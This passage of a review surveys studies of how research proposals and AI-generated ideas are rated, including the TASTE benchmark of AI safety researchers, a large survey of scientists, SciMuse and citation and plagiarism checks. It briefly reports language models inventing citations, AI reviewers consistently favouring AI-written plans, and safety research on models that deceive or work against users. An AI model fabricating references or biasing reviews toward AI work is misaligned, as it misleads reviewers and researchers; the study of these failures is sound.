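An invented proposal shows how far the two rubrics can diverge. A team suspects that training on computer code improves language models' arithmetic because of how code is structured, and not just because it contains many numbers. The team plans to train nine small models from scratch: three on web text, three on web text plus code, and three on web text chosen to contain as many numbers as the code. It will compare them on a public arithmetic test. Each model takes about 170 GPU hours to train, for a total of roughly 1,500.

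A version that uses less compute leaves out the text with extra numbers and trains four smaller models in 150 GPU hours. The table gives scores for both versions, using AlphaIdeaBench's academic budget.

| Scale | Full version | Cheaper version |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaIdeaBench, budget (1–5) | 1 | 4 |
| AlphaIdeaBench, verification (1–5) | 5 | 4 |
| AlphaIdeaBench, testability (1–5) | 5 | 4 |
| TIGER, feasibility (0–4) | 4 | 1 |

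The full version could settle the question, but 200 GPU hours is enough to train only one of its nine models, so it gets the lowest budget score on AlphaIdeaBench. The expense doesn't affect its TIGER score because many laboratories could afford it. The cheaper version fits the budget, but if the models trained on code do better, the numbers in the code might be the reason, and this version lacks the comparison needed to check. On AlphaIdeaBench, it loses one point each for verification and testability, because only the top scores require a plan for addressing rival explanations. On TIGER, the missing comparison undermines the main claim, although a generous rater might give a 2.

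The three AlphaIdeaBench scores average 3.7 for the full version and 4.0 for the one that uses less compute, so the two rubrics rank the proposals in opposite orders. A student with 200 GPU hours would do better to run a small version of all three conditions than either proposal as written, but neither ranking shows this.

Raters could also disagree about the budget score itself. One might give the plan a 1 because it is far over budget as written, while another might give it a 3 because a proof of concept with smaller models would fit. Written descriptions rarely settle every such case, but training can help. In *Grant Peer Review*, Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015) asked 75 public health professors to score short proposal summaries on the US National Institutes of Health scale. Those who had watched a short training video scored more accurately and agreed more with one another, including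 the experienced reviewers. Similar training for AlphaIdeaBench could teach raters whether to score the plan as written or a scaled-down version.

### Choosing between the designs

Separate scores are more useful to someone who has to act on them. A low score on TIGER's scale might mean that the team needs equipment it cannot get or just one more control group, and these problems have different remedies. Training a model does not require a merged score either, since TIGER already subtracts several penalties and could subtract one more.

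A stated budget makes clear whom a score applies to. The full arithmetic proposal scores 1 on the academic budget but about 4 on the lab budget, because it needs 1,500 GPU hours and the lab budget allows 2,000. However, a team with other resources has to score the proposal again. TIGER leaves its judge to decide what access to data and equipment is plausible. That may work when one model is the only rater, but people on a panel would probably go back to each imagining a different laboratory.

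#### Whether to reward detail

Raters seem to like detail even when the rubric does not require it. In *Ideation Arena*, systems' overall quality ratings followed their specificity ratings especially closely, and the weakest systems often wrote something closer to an abstract than a full proposal. When Chen and colleagues adjusted the rankings for length, the new rankings correlated with the originals at 0.75 to 0.88, so length explains part of the order but not most of it.

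Extra text may raise feasibility scores in particular. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* compares authors' next revisions of 26 ideas with a language model's rewrites of the same unrevised ideas. The rewrites averaged 641 words and the authors' revisions 504. A model judge found the rewrite more feasible in 16 pairs and the authors' revision more feasible in 8, but slightly preferred the authors' revisions overall, 13 to 10. With so few pairs, the difference in feasibility could be due to chance.

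Some rubrics explicitly reward detail. Zhang (2026), in *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation*, had a small model improve its own ideas and score them for specific methods, datasets, baselines and metrics. The average score rose from 3.9 to 6.4 when the model rewrote every idea. Judges from other model families also preferred the rewritten ideas in a blind check of 72 items. But the rubric rewarded the same details that rewriting adds, so the gain does not show that the ideas would work better. Vasu and colleagues at least scored specificity separately from feasibility.

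Detail deserves credit when it lets a rater check something. A rater can tell that the arithmetic proposal needs 1,500 GPU hours only because it gives the number of models and the hours each one takes. A list of software libraries would make the proposal longer without helping anyone judge its design or how much compute it needs. TIGER's leniency about missing detail suits its very short ideas, which lose reward if they exceed 2,000 characters, but a rater who has to check a budget needs a fuller plan.

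## TASTE: how far AI safety researchers agree about proposals

Researchers can get raters to agree by writing a more precise rubric, or by letting them discuss their disagreements and then keeping only the judgments they feel sure about. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tried the second approach in *TASTE*, using proposals in AI safety, the study of how to prevent AI systems from causing harm. Many questions in this field concern AI systems that don't exist yet, so experiments can't always settle them and much depends on expert opinion.

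Ten safety researchers rated 135 proposals. At first, they agreed 53% of the time on which of two proposals was better, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Agreement was 68% for judgments that a researcher held with strong confidence after a discussion. The team used the clearest of these judgments to test 19 language models, and the best model matched the researchers 60% of the time.

### Where the proposals came from

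The team started with 93 proposals that professional researchers had written for the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. The proposals covered three areas: keeping AI systems safe even if they work against their users, building flawed models on purpose to study how the flaws arise, and supervising models more capable than their supervisors.

Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, read each proposal and suggested questions that might have motivated it. The team discarded questions that were vague or gave away the proposal's main insight, added some of its own, and ended up with 45. For each question, Opus 4.6 wrote 80 short proposals and graded them to select 20. A Claude agent then picked three, favouring those that resembled the human proposals, because the team had found this resemblance to be a sign of quality. Opus 4.6 polished these and cut them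 to 200 to 250 words.

The raters therefore saw only proposals that had passed several rounds of selection. That probably made agreement harder, because raters' errors matter more when proposals are close in quality. On the five-point overall scale, 72% of all scores were 2 or 3.

### The rating form

Each researcher saw a question with its three proposals side by side and gave every proposal three scores from 1 to 5. The high-level score covers the problem, the research question and the intended deliverable. The approach score covers the planned method. On the overall score, which the team told raters to focus on, a 1 is a typical idea from a language model, a 3 is what a junior researcher on a fellowship might suggest, and a 5 is worthy of an experienced full-time researcher. Raters also rated their confidence for each question as weak, medium or strong.

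Unlike AlphaIdeaBench's rubric, the form has no feasibility score. Raters knew the budget was two fellows for four months, with unlimited use of Claude and $15,000 a month each for computing. But the team asked them not to penalise a proposal for running slightly over, since someone would adjust its scope later. A high overall score on TASTE is therefore weak evidence that two fellows could finish the project as written.

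### Solo rating, discussion and revision

Four researchers, A, B, C and D, rated the proposals for each question. They first scored alone, with 90 minutes for a batch of five questions, or about six minutes per proposal. A then discussed the batch with B for an hour, and C did the same with D. Afterwards, each researcher revised their own scores, and partners could still disagree.

The team measured agreement by comparing A's preferences with those of C and D. Comparing A with B after their discussion would reveal little, because one might have persuaded the other. Similarly, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026), language models that read one another's reviews of conference papers gave more similar ratings, but these matched human ratings no better.

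The team inferred preferences from the overall scores and left out ties. The table shows how often researchers from different pairs preferred the same proposal out of two that answered the same question.

| First researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgments | 53% | 49% |

After discussion, agreement fell slightly across all judgments and rose only among the strongly confident ones. Perhaps talking to a colleague helps researchers learn which of their opinions deserve confidence. But the 68% comes from only 58 comparisons, so its margin of error is at least 12 points and the rise from 59% could be due to chance. One researcher supplied 30 of the 58 comparisons, and that researcher's agreement with others hardly rose, from 59% on all solo judgments to 62% on confident judgments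 after discussion.

Baig and colleagues tested whether discussion helps only by combining two opinions. They averaged researchers' confident solo scores with their partners' solo scores, and agreement was 57%, no better than without averaging. This suggests that the conversation itself adds something, such as a chance to catch mistakes, though this comparison is also small.

Requiring a gap of at least two points between the scores raised agreement further, from 68% to 83%, but left only 18 comparisons. The team had more data when it compared proposals written for different questions. Among confident judgments after discussion, the two-point requirement raised agreement on these comparisons from 64% to 79% and left 135 of them. Before discussion, agreement was only 59% under the same confidence and gap requirements. This is better evidence that discussion helps, although a few proposals appear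 in many of the comparisons.

The team also ran a separate comparison of human and AI proposals without discussion or confidence ratings. Each side won about half the time. Raters also agreed with one another only about half the time, and ratings that noisy would produce a tie even if one side were better, so the result doesn't show that the AI proposals were as good.

### Why the researchers disagreed

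The team recorded the discussions and had Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model from June 2026, summarise the disagreements and sort them by main cause. The shares are approximate because a model both devised and applied the categories.

| Main cause | Share of 129 disagreements |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
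| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Almost a quarter of the disagreements came from misreading or confusing text. These are the easiest to fix, since a partner can point to the sentence the other person missed. Six minutes per proposal may also have been too little time to read carefully. Gaps in knowledge of earlier work particularly affect grounding ratings, because a rater who doesn't know that a study already exists will give the proposal too much credit for originality. A literature search before rating could prevent some of these errors.

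Disagreements about factual predictions are harder to resolve. If one researcher expects a technique to work on larger models and another doesn't, they may have to run the experiment to find out. Baig and colleagues recommend that researchers rate proposals in narrower areas of expertise, which might reduce such disagreements but would leave fewer qualified raters for each proposal.

No experiment can settle how to weigh novelty against tractability. In one discussion, a researcher favoured the simplest proposal as a sensible first step, while their partner found it unoriginal and preferred another. Each understood the other's reasons but kept their own ranking. As with TIGER's merged scale, the overall score doesn't show why they disagreed.

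### From ratings to 92 pairs

The benchmark consists of pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores after discussion. That researcher's preference is treated as the correct answer. Most pairs combine proposals for different questions, which is possible because every proposal was scored on the same scale.

This produced 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so the team limited each proposal to ten appearances. That left 92 pairs made from 50 proposals. One researcher still supplied the answers for 38 of the 92 pairs.

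The team estimates that human experts would match these answers 77% of the time. For most pairs, the estimate combines scores from different people rather than using a second person's comparison of the same two proposals. Suppose researcher A gave proposal P a 4 and proposal Q a 2, and P and Q answer different questions. The researchers who rated P may not have rated Q, so the team drew one score for P at random from the two researchers who had rated it but had not discussed it with A, and drew a score for Q in the same way. The draw agreed with A if P's score was higher than Q's. The team excluded pairs whose drawn scores were equal, which left 85 pairs.

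This method mimics a panel in which each proposal goes to a different reviewer and the higher score wins. It probably understates how well one expert would do after seeing both proposals, since some reviewers score more generously than others. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals. The estimate also depends on which pairs the team removed to limit repeated proposals, and it ranged from 70% to 82% when the team made most of those removals at random.

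### How the models scored

In the main test, a model received two proposals and the rating instructions, and predicted which proposal a particular researcher had scored higher. The team averaged the model's predictions over both orders of the proposals, and over versions with and without the questions that the proposals answered. The table gives results for five of the 19 models.

| | All 92 pairs | Different questions, shown (74 pairs) | Same question, shown (18 pairs) | Same question, hidden (18 pairs) |
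|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60% | 69% | 31% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 59% | 66% | 33% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 52% | 22% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 49% | 28% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 47% | 22% | 56% |

With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points, so even Fable 5's score is hard to distinguish from guessing. If all 19 models had guessed independently, the best would have reached 60% between a third and half of the time. Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 did better than guessing. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned more, and from 46% to 58% when it scored one proposal at a time. However, both tests used the same pairs, so the same lucky answers could have helped in each.

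Models did especially badly when both proposals answered the same question and the models could see that question. The team told both the researchers and the models to judge a proposal's content, not how well it answered the question, but the models often didn't follow this instruction. For same-question pairs, 42% of the models' written justifications relied mainly on how well the proposals answered the question, compared with 5% for pairs from different questions. Hiding the question raised the average accuracy of five leading models by 17 points, though only to about the level of guessing.

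The order of the proposals also affected the models' answers. Swapping them changed the probability that Qwen3.7-Max gave to a proposal by 25 percentage points on average. Much of this was general inconsistency, because its answers also moved by 16 points when the team repeated a question in the same order. Fable 5's answers moved by only 4 points in either case. Models that were more sensitive to order tended to score lower, even after the team averaged over both orders.

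The team also had five models compare the proposals on importance, tractability and novelty. The models' importance scores closely matched their overall choices but hardly matched the researchers' choices. The researchers tended to prefer proposals that the models scored as more novel and less tractable. Opus 4.8's novelty scores correlated at 0.51 with the researchers' preferences, so choosing the proposal with the higher novelty score might have predicted those preferences better than the model's overall choices, which were right 55% of the time. The researchers' preference for less tractable proposals is another reason not to treat TASTE as a measure of feasibility.

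#### How large the gap to human experts is

The 17-point gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is uncertain. Excluding the four most frequent proposals leaves 52 pairs, and on those the human estimate falls to 70% while Fable 5's score rises to 62%. Changing the prompt also changed some results considerably. Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62% when the team asked the model for its own opinion instead of a prediction about a researcher, and Kimi K3 reached 66% when the prompt also included examples of earlier ratings.

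The comparison also favours the humans because the researchers, unlike the models, had talked to a colleague before giving their final scores. But errors in the answer key don't fully explain the models' low scores. Even on the 63 pairs where the other researchers mostly supported the designated answer, Fable 5 was right 64% of the time and Kimi K3 57%.

These results may already be out of date, because no TASTE scores appear to be public for newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2, which came out in November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Newer models do very well on a related skill, designing machine-learning experiments. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), models and human experts designed a series of these experiments, and a separate coding agent carried them out. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human attempts with less than half the computing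 time, though the 95% confidence interval runs from slightly less time than the humans used to under a quarter of it.

In that test, a model gets the result of each experiment before it designs the next, and a numerical score shows whether it is making progress. On TASTE, it has to choose between proposals from their text alone. A model could therefore be good at improving its experiments and still be poor at choosing between untested proposals. *rTaste* (2026) also reports that research agents were relatively weak at judging the experiments they had proposed.

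### What the filtering leaves out

Filtering gives a more reliable answer key but removes most of the difficult choices. Discussion left 285 comparisons without ties between proposals for the same question. Researchers were strongly confident in only 58 of these, and only 18 of those 58 also had a two-point gap, so TASTE represents about 6% of the comparisons. Selection panels often have to choose between proposals that look almost equally good, and the 77% estimate does not measure how well experts would agree on those.

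Agreement on new proposals could also be lower because the team tested its filters on the same ratings it used to build the benchmark. The team also collected ratings from four of the researchers on another 24 questions but left them out, partly because agreement was much lower. Those proposals came from a different process that started from published papers, so the lower agreement does not show that the method failed. An independent group would need to repeat the whole procedure to learn how well it works elsewhere.

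Even perfect agreement would not show that the researchers were right. All ten came from two AI safety organisations and may share assumptions about which research matters. If they all expect a technique to work and it doesn't, they will agree about a proposal that depends on it and all be wrong. The benchmark did not include running the proposals, so it contains no evidence of how the preferred ones would have turned out or how accurately the researchers had forecast the results.

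Researchers can test safety ideas directly when the goal is measurable. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) compared methods that AI agents and 28 experienced researchers developed to reduce problems such as deception in a language model. The best automated methods beat the human ones, and starting the agents from human ideas did not improve their results. The human researchers proposed methods rather than rating them, so the study does not show that TASTE's raters chose badly. But it is a reason not to assume that a model is wrong whenever it disagrees with an expert.

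Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, do not assume that a model is wrong when it chooses a different research direction from a paper's human authors. They record whether it makes that choice consistently or changes its answer between trials. TASTE lowers a model's score in both cases. An unstable choice is a fault whatever the right answer is, but a consistent one might reflect better judgment than the expert's, and finding out would require running the experiments.

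## Scientists in other fields rate ideas built on their own papers

Some of the safety researchers in TASTE disagreed because one of them did not know the earlier work, a problem that scientists should not have when rating ideas built on their own papers. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, asked scientists to rate ideas that language models had produced from the background of the scientists' own recent papers in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences. (A later version of the study is titled *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*.) The scientists supplied 25,139 sets of ratings. They were most willing to pursue ideas they thought were probably true, and feasibility mattered less than half as much.

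### From a preprint to five hypotheses

The team collected 121,640 preprints, papers that authors post online, often before peer review. About 68% were in biology, 20% in medicine, 9% in the social sciences and 3% in chemistry. The team left out arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science, partly because models have usually seen its papers in training.

The model o3-mini summarised each paper's background and ended with the question the paper addressed, leaving out the authors' answer. The team discarded any summary with a sentence too similar to the authors' hypotheses. Then 26 models read the summaries and proposed their own hypotheses. Two people checked 300 summaries for hints about the direction of the authors' answer. One found no hints in 82% of them, and the other found none in 92%.

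One summary described conflicting reports on how gut bacteria affect the lifespan of fruit flies. The authors hypothesized that bacteria shorten life on protein-rich diets and extend it on protein-poor ones. The model o4-mini proposed that bacteria shorten life by speeding up the decline of the gut wall, and Gemma 3 12B proposed that they have no effect once the flies absorb the same nutrients. Models rarely predict no effect. In a sample of 10,000 papers, the 18 models tested did so in 0.01% to 0.33% of cases, compared with 1.03% for the authors.

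Each author received five AI hypotheses, which the team chose to be as different from one another as possible. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and some are very small, so current systems could probably do better. The hypotheses were one to three sentences long, with no method or experiment plan, so they were not full research proposals.

### What the scales measured

| Scale | Lowest score | Highest score |
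|---|---|---|
| Novelty (1–9) | Rephrases the background | Takes an unconventional path and would have many interesting implications if true |
| Feasibility (1–9) | Nobody could measure the variables or design a test | States a clear relationship, and the rater can easily picture an experiment |
| Probability (1–9) | Incoherent and very likely false | Very likely true, even without a test |
| Willingness (1–7) | The author would not study it in a new paper | The author would very much like to |

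Feasibility here is close to what other studies call testability. The scale doesn't mention money, time or equipment. A hypothesis that needs a 20-year trial with 50,000 patients could score 9, because any medical researcher can picture the trial. These scores are therefore not comparable with those from Si and colleagues' reviewers, who were considering what a PhD student could do in one or two months.

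Authors had to answer three practice questions correctly before they could start. They also knew the ideas came from AI, so their opinion of AI may have affected their ratings.

### Who replied

The team invited 112,101 scientists, of whom 6,749 (6%) took part and 5,259 (4.7%) gave usable ratings. Respondents and non-respondents were similar in career length, publications, citations and how much of their earlier work involved AI. Weighting the data to correct for the remaining differences hardly changed the results.

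However, none of these measures shows what people thought of AI. The invitation said that the ideas came from AI, and the team received both hostile messages and offers to collaborate. The average willingness is too high if enthusiasts were more likely to reply, and too low if critics were. The low response rate matters less for the main results, because they come from comparing ideas that the same person rated.

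### Probability counts for more than feasibility

Bao and colleagues compared each rating with the same scientist's average. When a scientist rated an idea's probability one point above their own average, their willingness to pursue it was 0.31 points higher, with the other ratings held constant. The increase was 0.13 points for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty.

Feasibility might have mattered more if the scale had included cost. An author who thought an idea was too expensive could show it only by giving a lower willingness score. The same person gave all the ratings within about 15 minutes, so a general liking for an idea could have raised all of its scores.

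An experiment is most informative when its outcome is uncertain, which on this scale is a 5, because confirming a hypothesis that everyone already expects to be true teaches researchers little. A preference for probable ideas is therefore a poor guide to choosing informative experiments, though it is understandable in someone who needs publishable results.

### Authors as judges of ideas like their own

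The team measured how similar each AI idea was to the author's own hypotheses on a scale where identical texts score 1. Ideas that scored 0.1 higher on similarity were rated 0.34 points higher for probability, 0.23 points higher for feasibility and 0.32 points lower for novelty. Their willingness ratings were also 0.13 points higher than expected from these other ratings.

Some of this may be bias, but authors can have good reasons to rate such ideas highly, since they have usually tested their own hypotheses already. If an AI idea resembles one that their experiments supported, a high probability score partly reflects a known result, and they know the experiment is feasible because they have done it. Their ratings are therefore better informed but less useful as evidence of how well scientists can predict the results of new experiments.

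Authors also know about unpublished failed attempts that an outside reviewer would miss, but they may be too hard on an idea that contradicts their own theory. Only the papers' own authors rated the ideas, so a second rater from a rival group could help separate what authors know from their loyalty to a theory. The survey asked what authors would be willing to study, not what they went on to do, so it can't show whether the ideas they rated as probable were true.

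### Fields and seniority

Social scientists gave the AI ideas the lowest scores for novelty, feasibility and probability. Bao and colleagues suggest that models do worse in fields with many competing theories because there is no consensus for them to reproduce. Social scientists may also be stricter raters, since people in different fields can mean different things by a 6 on the same form.

After adjusting for the ratings, medical researchers were 0.23 points more willing to pursue an idea than social scientists. Probability also had slightly more influence in biology and medicine (0.33 points of willingness per point) than in social science (0.27). Feasibility did not differ noticeably in influence between fields.

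Senior scientists were less willing than junior scientists to pursue AI ideas, even though both groups rated the ideas about equally novel, feasible and probable. Most of this gap came from social science, where the most cited researchers were 0.51 points less willing than the least cited. In other fields, the difference was 0.06 to 0.12 points. Senior researchers may have less need for new ideas or less time to pursue them, so their reluctance does not show that the ideas were bad.

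### Model judges and a reward model

Three model judges rated the ideas on the same scales, and none of their ratings correlated with the scientists' above 0.35 on any quality. Telling the judges to use extreme scores barely spread out their ratings. But nobody measured how reliable the scientists' own ratings were, so the highest correlation a judge could reach is unknown. The judges also date from 2025, and newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra in *InsightPro*, have done better on other sets of ideas.

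The judges also rated the AI ideas as more novel. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave AI hypotheses an average of 6.67 and the authors' own hypotheses 4.36, while DeepSeek R1 gave them 7.30 and 6.20. On feasibility and probability, the authors' hypotheses scored only 2% to 4% higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

The team then used the scientists' ratings to train a reward model, which scores a text to predict how much people will like it. The training data consisted of pairs of ideas that the same scientist had rated differently. For each pair, training reduces this quantity:

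loss = −ln σ(Δ − λm), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here Δ is how much higher the model scores the idea the scientist preferred, m is the gap between the scientist's two ratings, and λ sets how much that gap matters. Suppose a scientist rated two ideas 8 and 5 for feasibility, and the model scores the first 3 points higher. If λ is 0, the loss is 0.05, because the order is clearly right. If λ is 1, the loss is 0.69, so training pushes the model's scores further apart.

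The table shows how often each model picked the idea that the scientist had rated higher. The biology model was trained and tested only on biology, so the comparison is approximate.

| Model | Feasibility | Probability | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best existing reward model for each quality | 53% | 55% | 51% |
| o4-mini Deep Research, scoring ideas separately | 41% | 55% | 43% |
| o4-mini Deep Research, choosing between two ideas | 59% | 61% | 61% |
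| New reward model for biology | 62% | 67% | 69% |

Some judges are less than 50% accurate when they rate ideas separately, apparently because they often give both ideas the same score, and a tie cannot count as a correct choice.

Bao and colleagues report that their reward models beat the strongest existing ones by "up to 27%". This is a relative gain in accuracy, so a rise from 51% to 65% counts as 27%, though it is only 14 percentage points. The average gain they report across the three qualities is also 14 percentage points. The gain is smaller against a model that chooses between two ideas directly. On feasibility, the biology model leads o4-mini Deep Research by only 3 points.

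The team also compared its models with human reviewers, who agreed on 61% of pairs of conference submissions. Those reviewers judged whole papers and did not know one another's tastes. The reward model predicts what scientists like, including any bias towards their own work. It receives the scientist's own hypotheses along with each idea, so it may gain accuracy by favouring ideas that resemble them. Beating 61% therefore does not show that it judges ideas better than a second expert would.

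### SciMuse: what group leaders find interesting

In *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs*, Gu and Krenn (2024) also tailored ideas to the people who rated them. Their system, SciMuse, used GPT-4 to propose joint projects for pairs of research group leaders at the Max Planck Society, a German research organisation. Only one member of each pair rated the idea, without knowing who the other was. Of the 267 leaders invited, 110 (41%) took part, nearly all of them from the natural sciences.

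Each leader received 48 ideas. For a third of them, GPT-4 received only the titles of both researchers' recent papers. For the rest, it also received two scientific concepts, one from each researcher's work. The team chose each pair of concepts either at random or because a model trained on a map of 58 million papers predicted that combining them would lead to highly cited work.

The leaders rated 4,451 ideas for interest on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 2.40 and the most common score was 1, but about a quarter of the ideas scored 4 or 5. Supplying concepts did not help, as ideas generated from titles alone averaged 2.41, compared with 2.45 for those with random concepts and 2.35 for those with concepts predicted to attract citations.

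In a small blind comparison, seven PhD students wrote 148 ideas, with ten minutes for each and no internet access. Six group leaders gave these ideas an average rating of 2.47, compared with 2.50 for GPT-4's ideas and 2.58 for GPT-5.2's. These differences could easily be due to chance, and ten minutes is very little time to think of a research project.

Leaders preferred ideas that involved a collaborator in a nearby field. As in the survey of preprint authors, this could mean that they prefer familiar ideas or that they can see more clearly how such ideas would work. Gu and Krenn also point out that an idea can be interesting but impractical for now.

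They also tested whether models could predict which ideas would score 4 or 5. Given one such idea and one lower-rated idea, GPT-4o ranked the better-rated one higher 67% of the time. A small neural network did so 63% of the time without the text of the ideas, using only data about the concepts and how they were connected in the literature. But in many pairs the two ideas were rated by different leaders, so the network may have partly learned which leaders give high scores.

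### One-page plans in physics and astronomy

*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* describes a study hosted by Kavli IPMU, a research institute at the University of Tokyo. The study kept each research idea fixed and compared only the plans for carrying it out. Experts supplied a title, background and goal for each of eight projects. For each project, a graduate student or postdoc who worked on the topic wrote a one-page plan, and ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek each wrote another in a single attempt in mid-2025.

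Four senior researchers then scored the 32 plans without knowing who had written them. Like members of a typical grant panel, they were not necessarily specialists in each topic. Two AI reviewers from 2026 used the same five-point form.

| Reviewer | Human plans, overall | AI plans, overall | Human plans, feasibility | AI plans, feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four researchers | 3.52 | 3.51 | 3.31 | 3.24 |
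| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.59 | 4.47 | 3.38 | 3.96 |
| ChatGPT Pro 5.5 | 3.47 | 4.41 | 3.13 | 3.80 |

Feasibility, which on this form covers the timeline and risks, was the AI plans' weakest quality for every reviewer. The researchers complained of unrealistic or suspiciously round timelines. The AI reviewers preferred the AI plans most strongly on clarity and structure, by more than a full point.

Even with the names hidden, the AI reviewers also correctly identified every plan as human or AI-written, while the researchers were right 72% of the time for human plans and 79% for AI plans. Asking one AI reviewer to score the plans before guessing who wrote them did not remove its preference, and the ChatGPT reviewer did not favour ChatGPT's plans more than the Claude reviewer did.

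The human reviewers gave the AI and human plans equal scores on average, but the results differed widely between projects. They preferred the human plan in five of the eight, but one thin human plan, on gravitational waves, scored only 2.4. The study reports that the AI plans' lead shrank as the human plan's score rose, with a correlation of −0.95, partly because the lead is calculated by subtracting the human score from the AI score. With only eight projects, one careless or unusually careful human writer can noticeably change the averages. The AI reviewers preferred the AI plans in all eight projects, so a funder relying on them would have ranked even the best human plan below the average AI plan for the same project.

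## Checking proposals against the literature

The scientists in Bao and colleagues' survey knew the literature behind each idea because they had written part of it. Most raters have to look it up or use software that does. They need to check whether the cited papers exist and support the claims they are cited for, whether the gap the proposal is meant to fill is still open, and whether someone has already published the idea.

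A proposal can pass some of these checks and fail others. It might cite real papers accurately and describe an unsolved problem, but suggest a method published two years earlier. That proposal is well grounded but not new. Another might seem new only because neither its author nor its raters found the paper it repeats.

### Citations and gaps

Language models sometimes invent papers, and sometimes cite real ones with the wrong authors, year or other details (*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, 2026). These errors now appear in published papers. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined all papers from three NLP conferences in 2024 and 2025 and found that nearly 300 cited at least one work that does not exist. Most of these papers were from 2025. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 3 references with fabricated details in the 2025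 proceedings of a computing education conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

Searching the literature while writing prevents most invented references. Moussa, Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *ScholarEval*, had several systems write feedback on research ideas and tested the links the systems cited. At least 14% to 23% of the links from four language models without search were invalid, compared with 1% of those from OpenAI Deep Research, which searches the web.

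However, a fabricated citation can have a working link. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analysed 100 fabricated citations in papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, and 29 of them used an identifier that belonged to an unrelated paper. Even when the link leads to the right paper, someone has to read it and compare it with the claim. Moussa and colleagues found claims that contradicted their cited sources when they checked a sample by hand.

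It is harder to check that a gap in the literature is real. "Nobody has tested this" is a claim about every paper ever written, and a reference list covers only a few of them. A proposal could cite ten papers that leave a problem open and miss the one that solved it.

Liu and colleagues give this task to a separate agent, which reads closely related methods and looks for a limitation they share. A third of the agent's main training score depends on how well its citations match those of a human-written paper on the same problem. This scoring encourages the agent to find the literature that experts used, but also penalizes it for citing a relevant paper that they missed.

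A proposal can also address a real gap in the literature without offering a new method, so Zhou and colleagues score the novelty of the problem and the method separately. A problem gets the lowest novelty score if earlier work has already posed and largely solved it, no matter how original the proposed method is.

### Experts who searched for the source

Reviewers may not notice that an idea is old unless they look for its source. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 NLP researchers to assume that AI-written research documents were plagiarised and to search for the originals. The 50 documents included 36 proposals newly generated by Si and colleagues' agent, four that Si and colleagues had published as examples, and ten papers from The AI Scientist.

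The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (every part of the method matches one or two earlier papers). A 4 meant much of the method came from two or three papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi counted scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism and emailed the source papers' authors to check.

Source authors confirmed a score of 4 or 5 for 12 of the 50 documents (24%). Another six also scored 4 or 5, but their source authors could not be reached. Including them raises the total to 18 (36%). Because the sample is small, the uncertainty range around the 24% is wide, from about 14% to 37%.

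Two of the four examples from Si and colleagues were among the 12. One proposed measuring a model's uncertainty with a "resonance graph". A 2023 paper had already described the same technique, but called the graph a "weighted adjacency matrix". Reviewers in the original study had not noticed the match, so the AI ideas may have been rated more novel partly because reviewers missed their sources.

It is unclear how much of the lead this explains, because Gupta and Pruthi did not test human proposals in the same way. Experts told to look for plagiarism might have found some in those too. The instruction may also have made the experts too suspicious, and source authors have a reason to see their own work in other people's. But these authors did not confirm every accusation, since they lowered the score by at least two points in four cases.

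Automatic detectors did poorly at identifying copied proposals, mainly because they could not find the source paper. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals and measured how often two models from 2024 detected the copying.

| What the model had to work with | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The source paper itself | 89% | 89% |
| A search of Semantic Scholar | 51% | 69% |
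| Only its own memory | 1% | 33% |

Neither the academic search system OpenScholar nor the commercial plagiarism checker Turnitin caught any of the 36 disguised papers it received. Every test item was a copy, so the figures don't show how often a detector would wrongly flag an original proposal. Newer models might do better.

### Can models tell which idea is new?

In October 2026, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) published *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026), a larger test of whether models can judge novelty. The test items came from ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews.

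Claude Opus 4.6 extracted every passage in which a reviewer praised or disputed a paper's originality. A PhD student checked 50 of these passages and agreed with the model's reading of 47. The team labelled an idea novel if most reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, and the paper was accepted with ratings in the top tenth of its research area. The less novel ideas came from rejected papers with ratings in the bottom tenth, where most reviewers disputed the idea's originality and none praised it.

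This produced 154 novel and 145 less novel ideas. Each idea was an abstract from which Opus 4.6 had removed test results and comparisons with other methods. The team then paired each novel idea with a less novel one from the same area.

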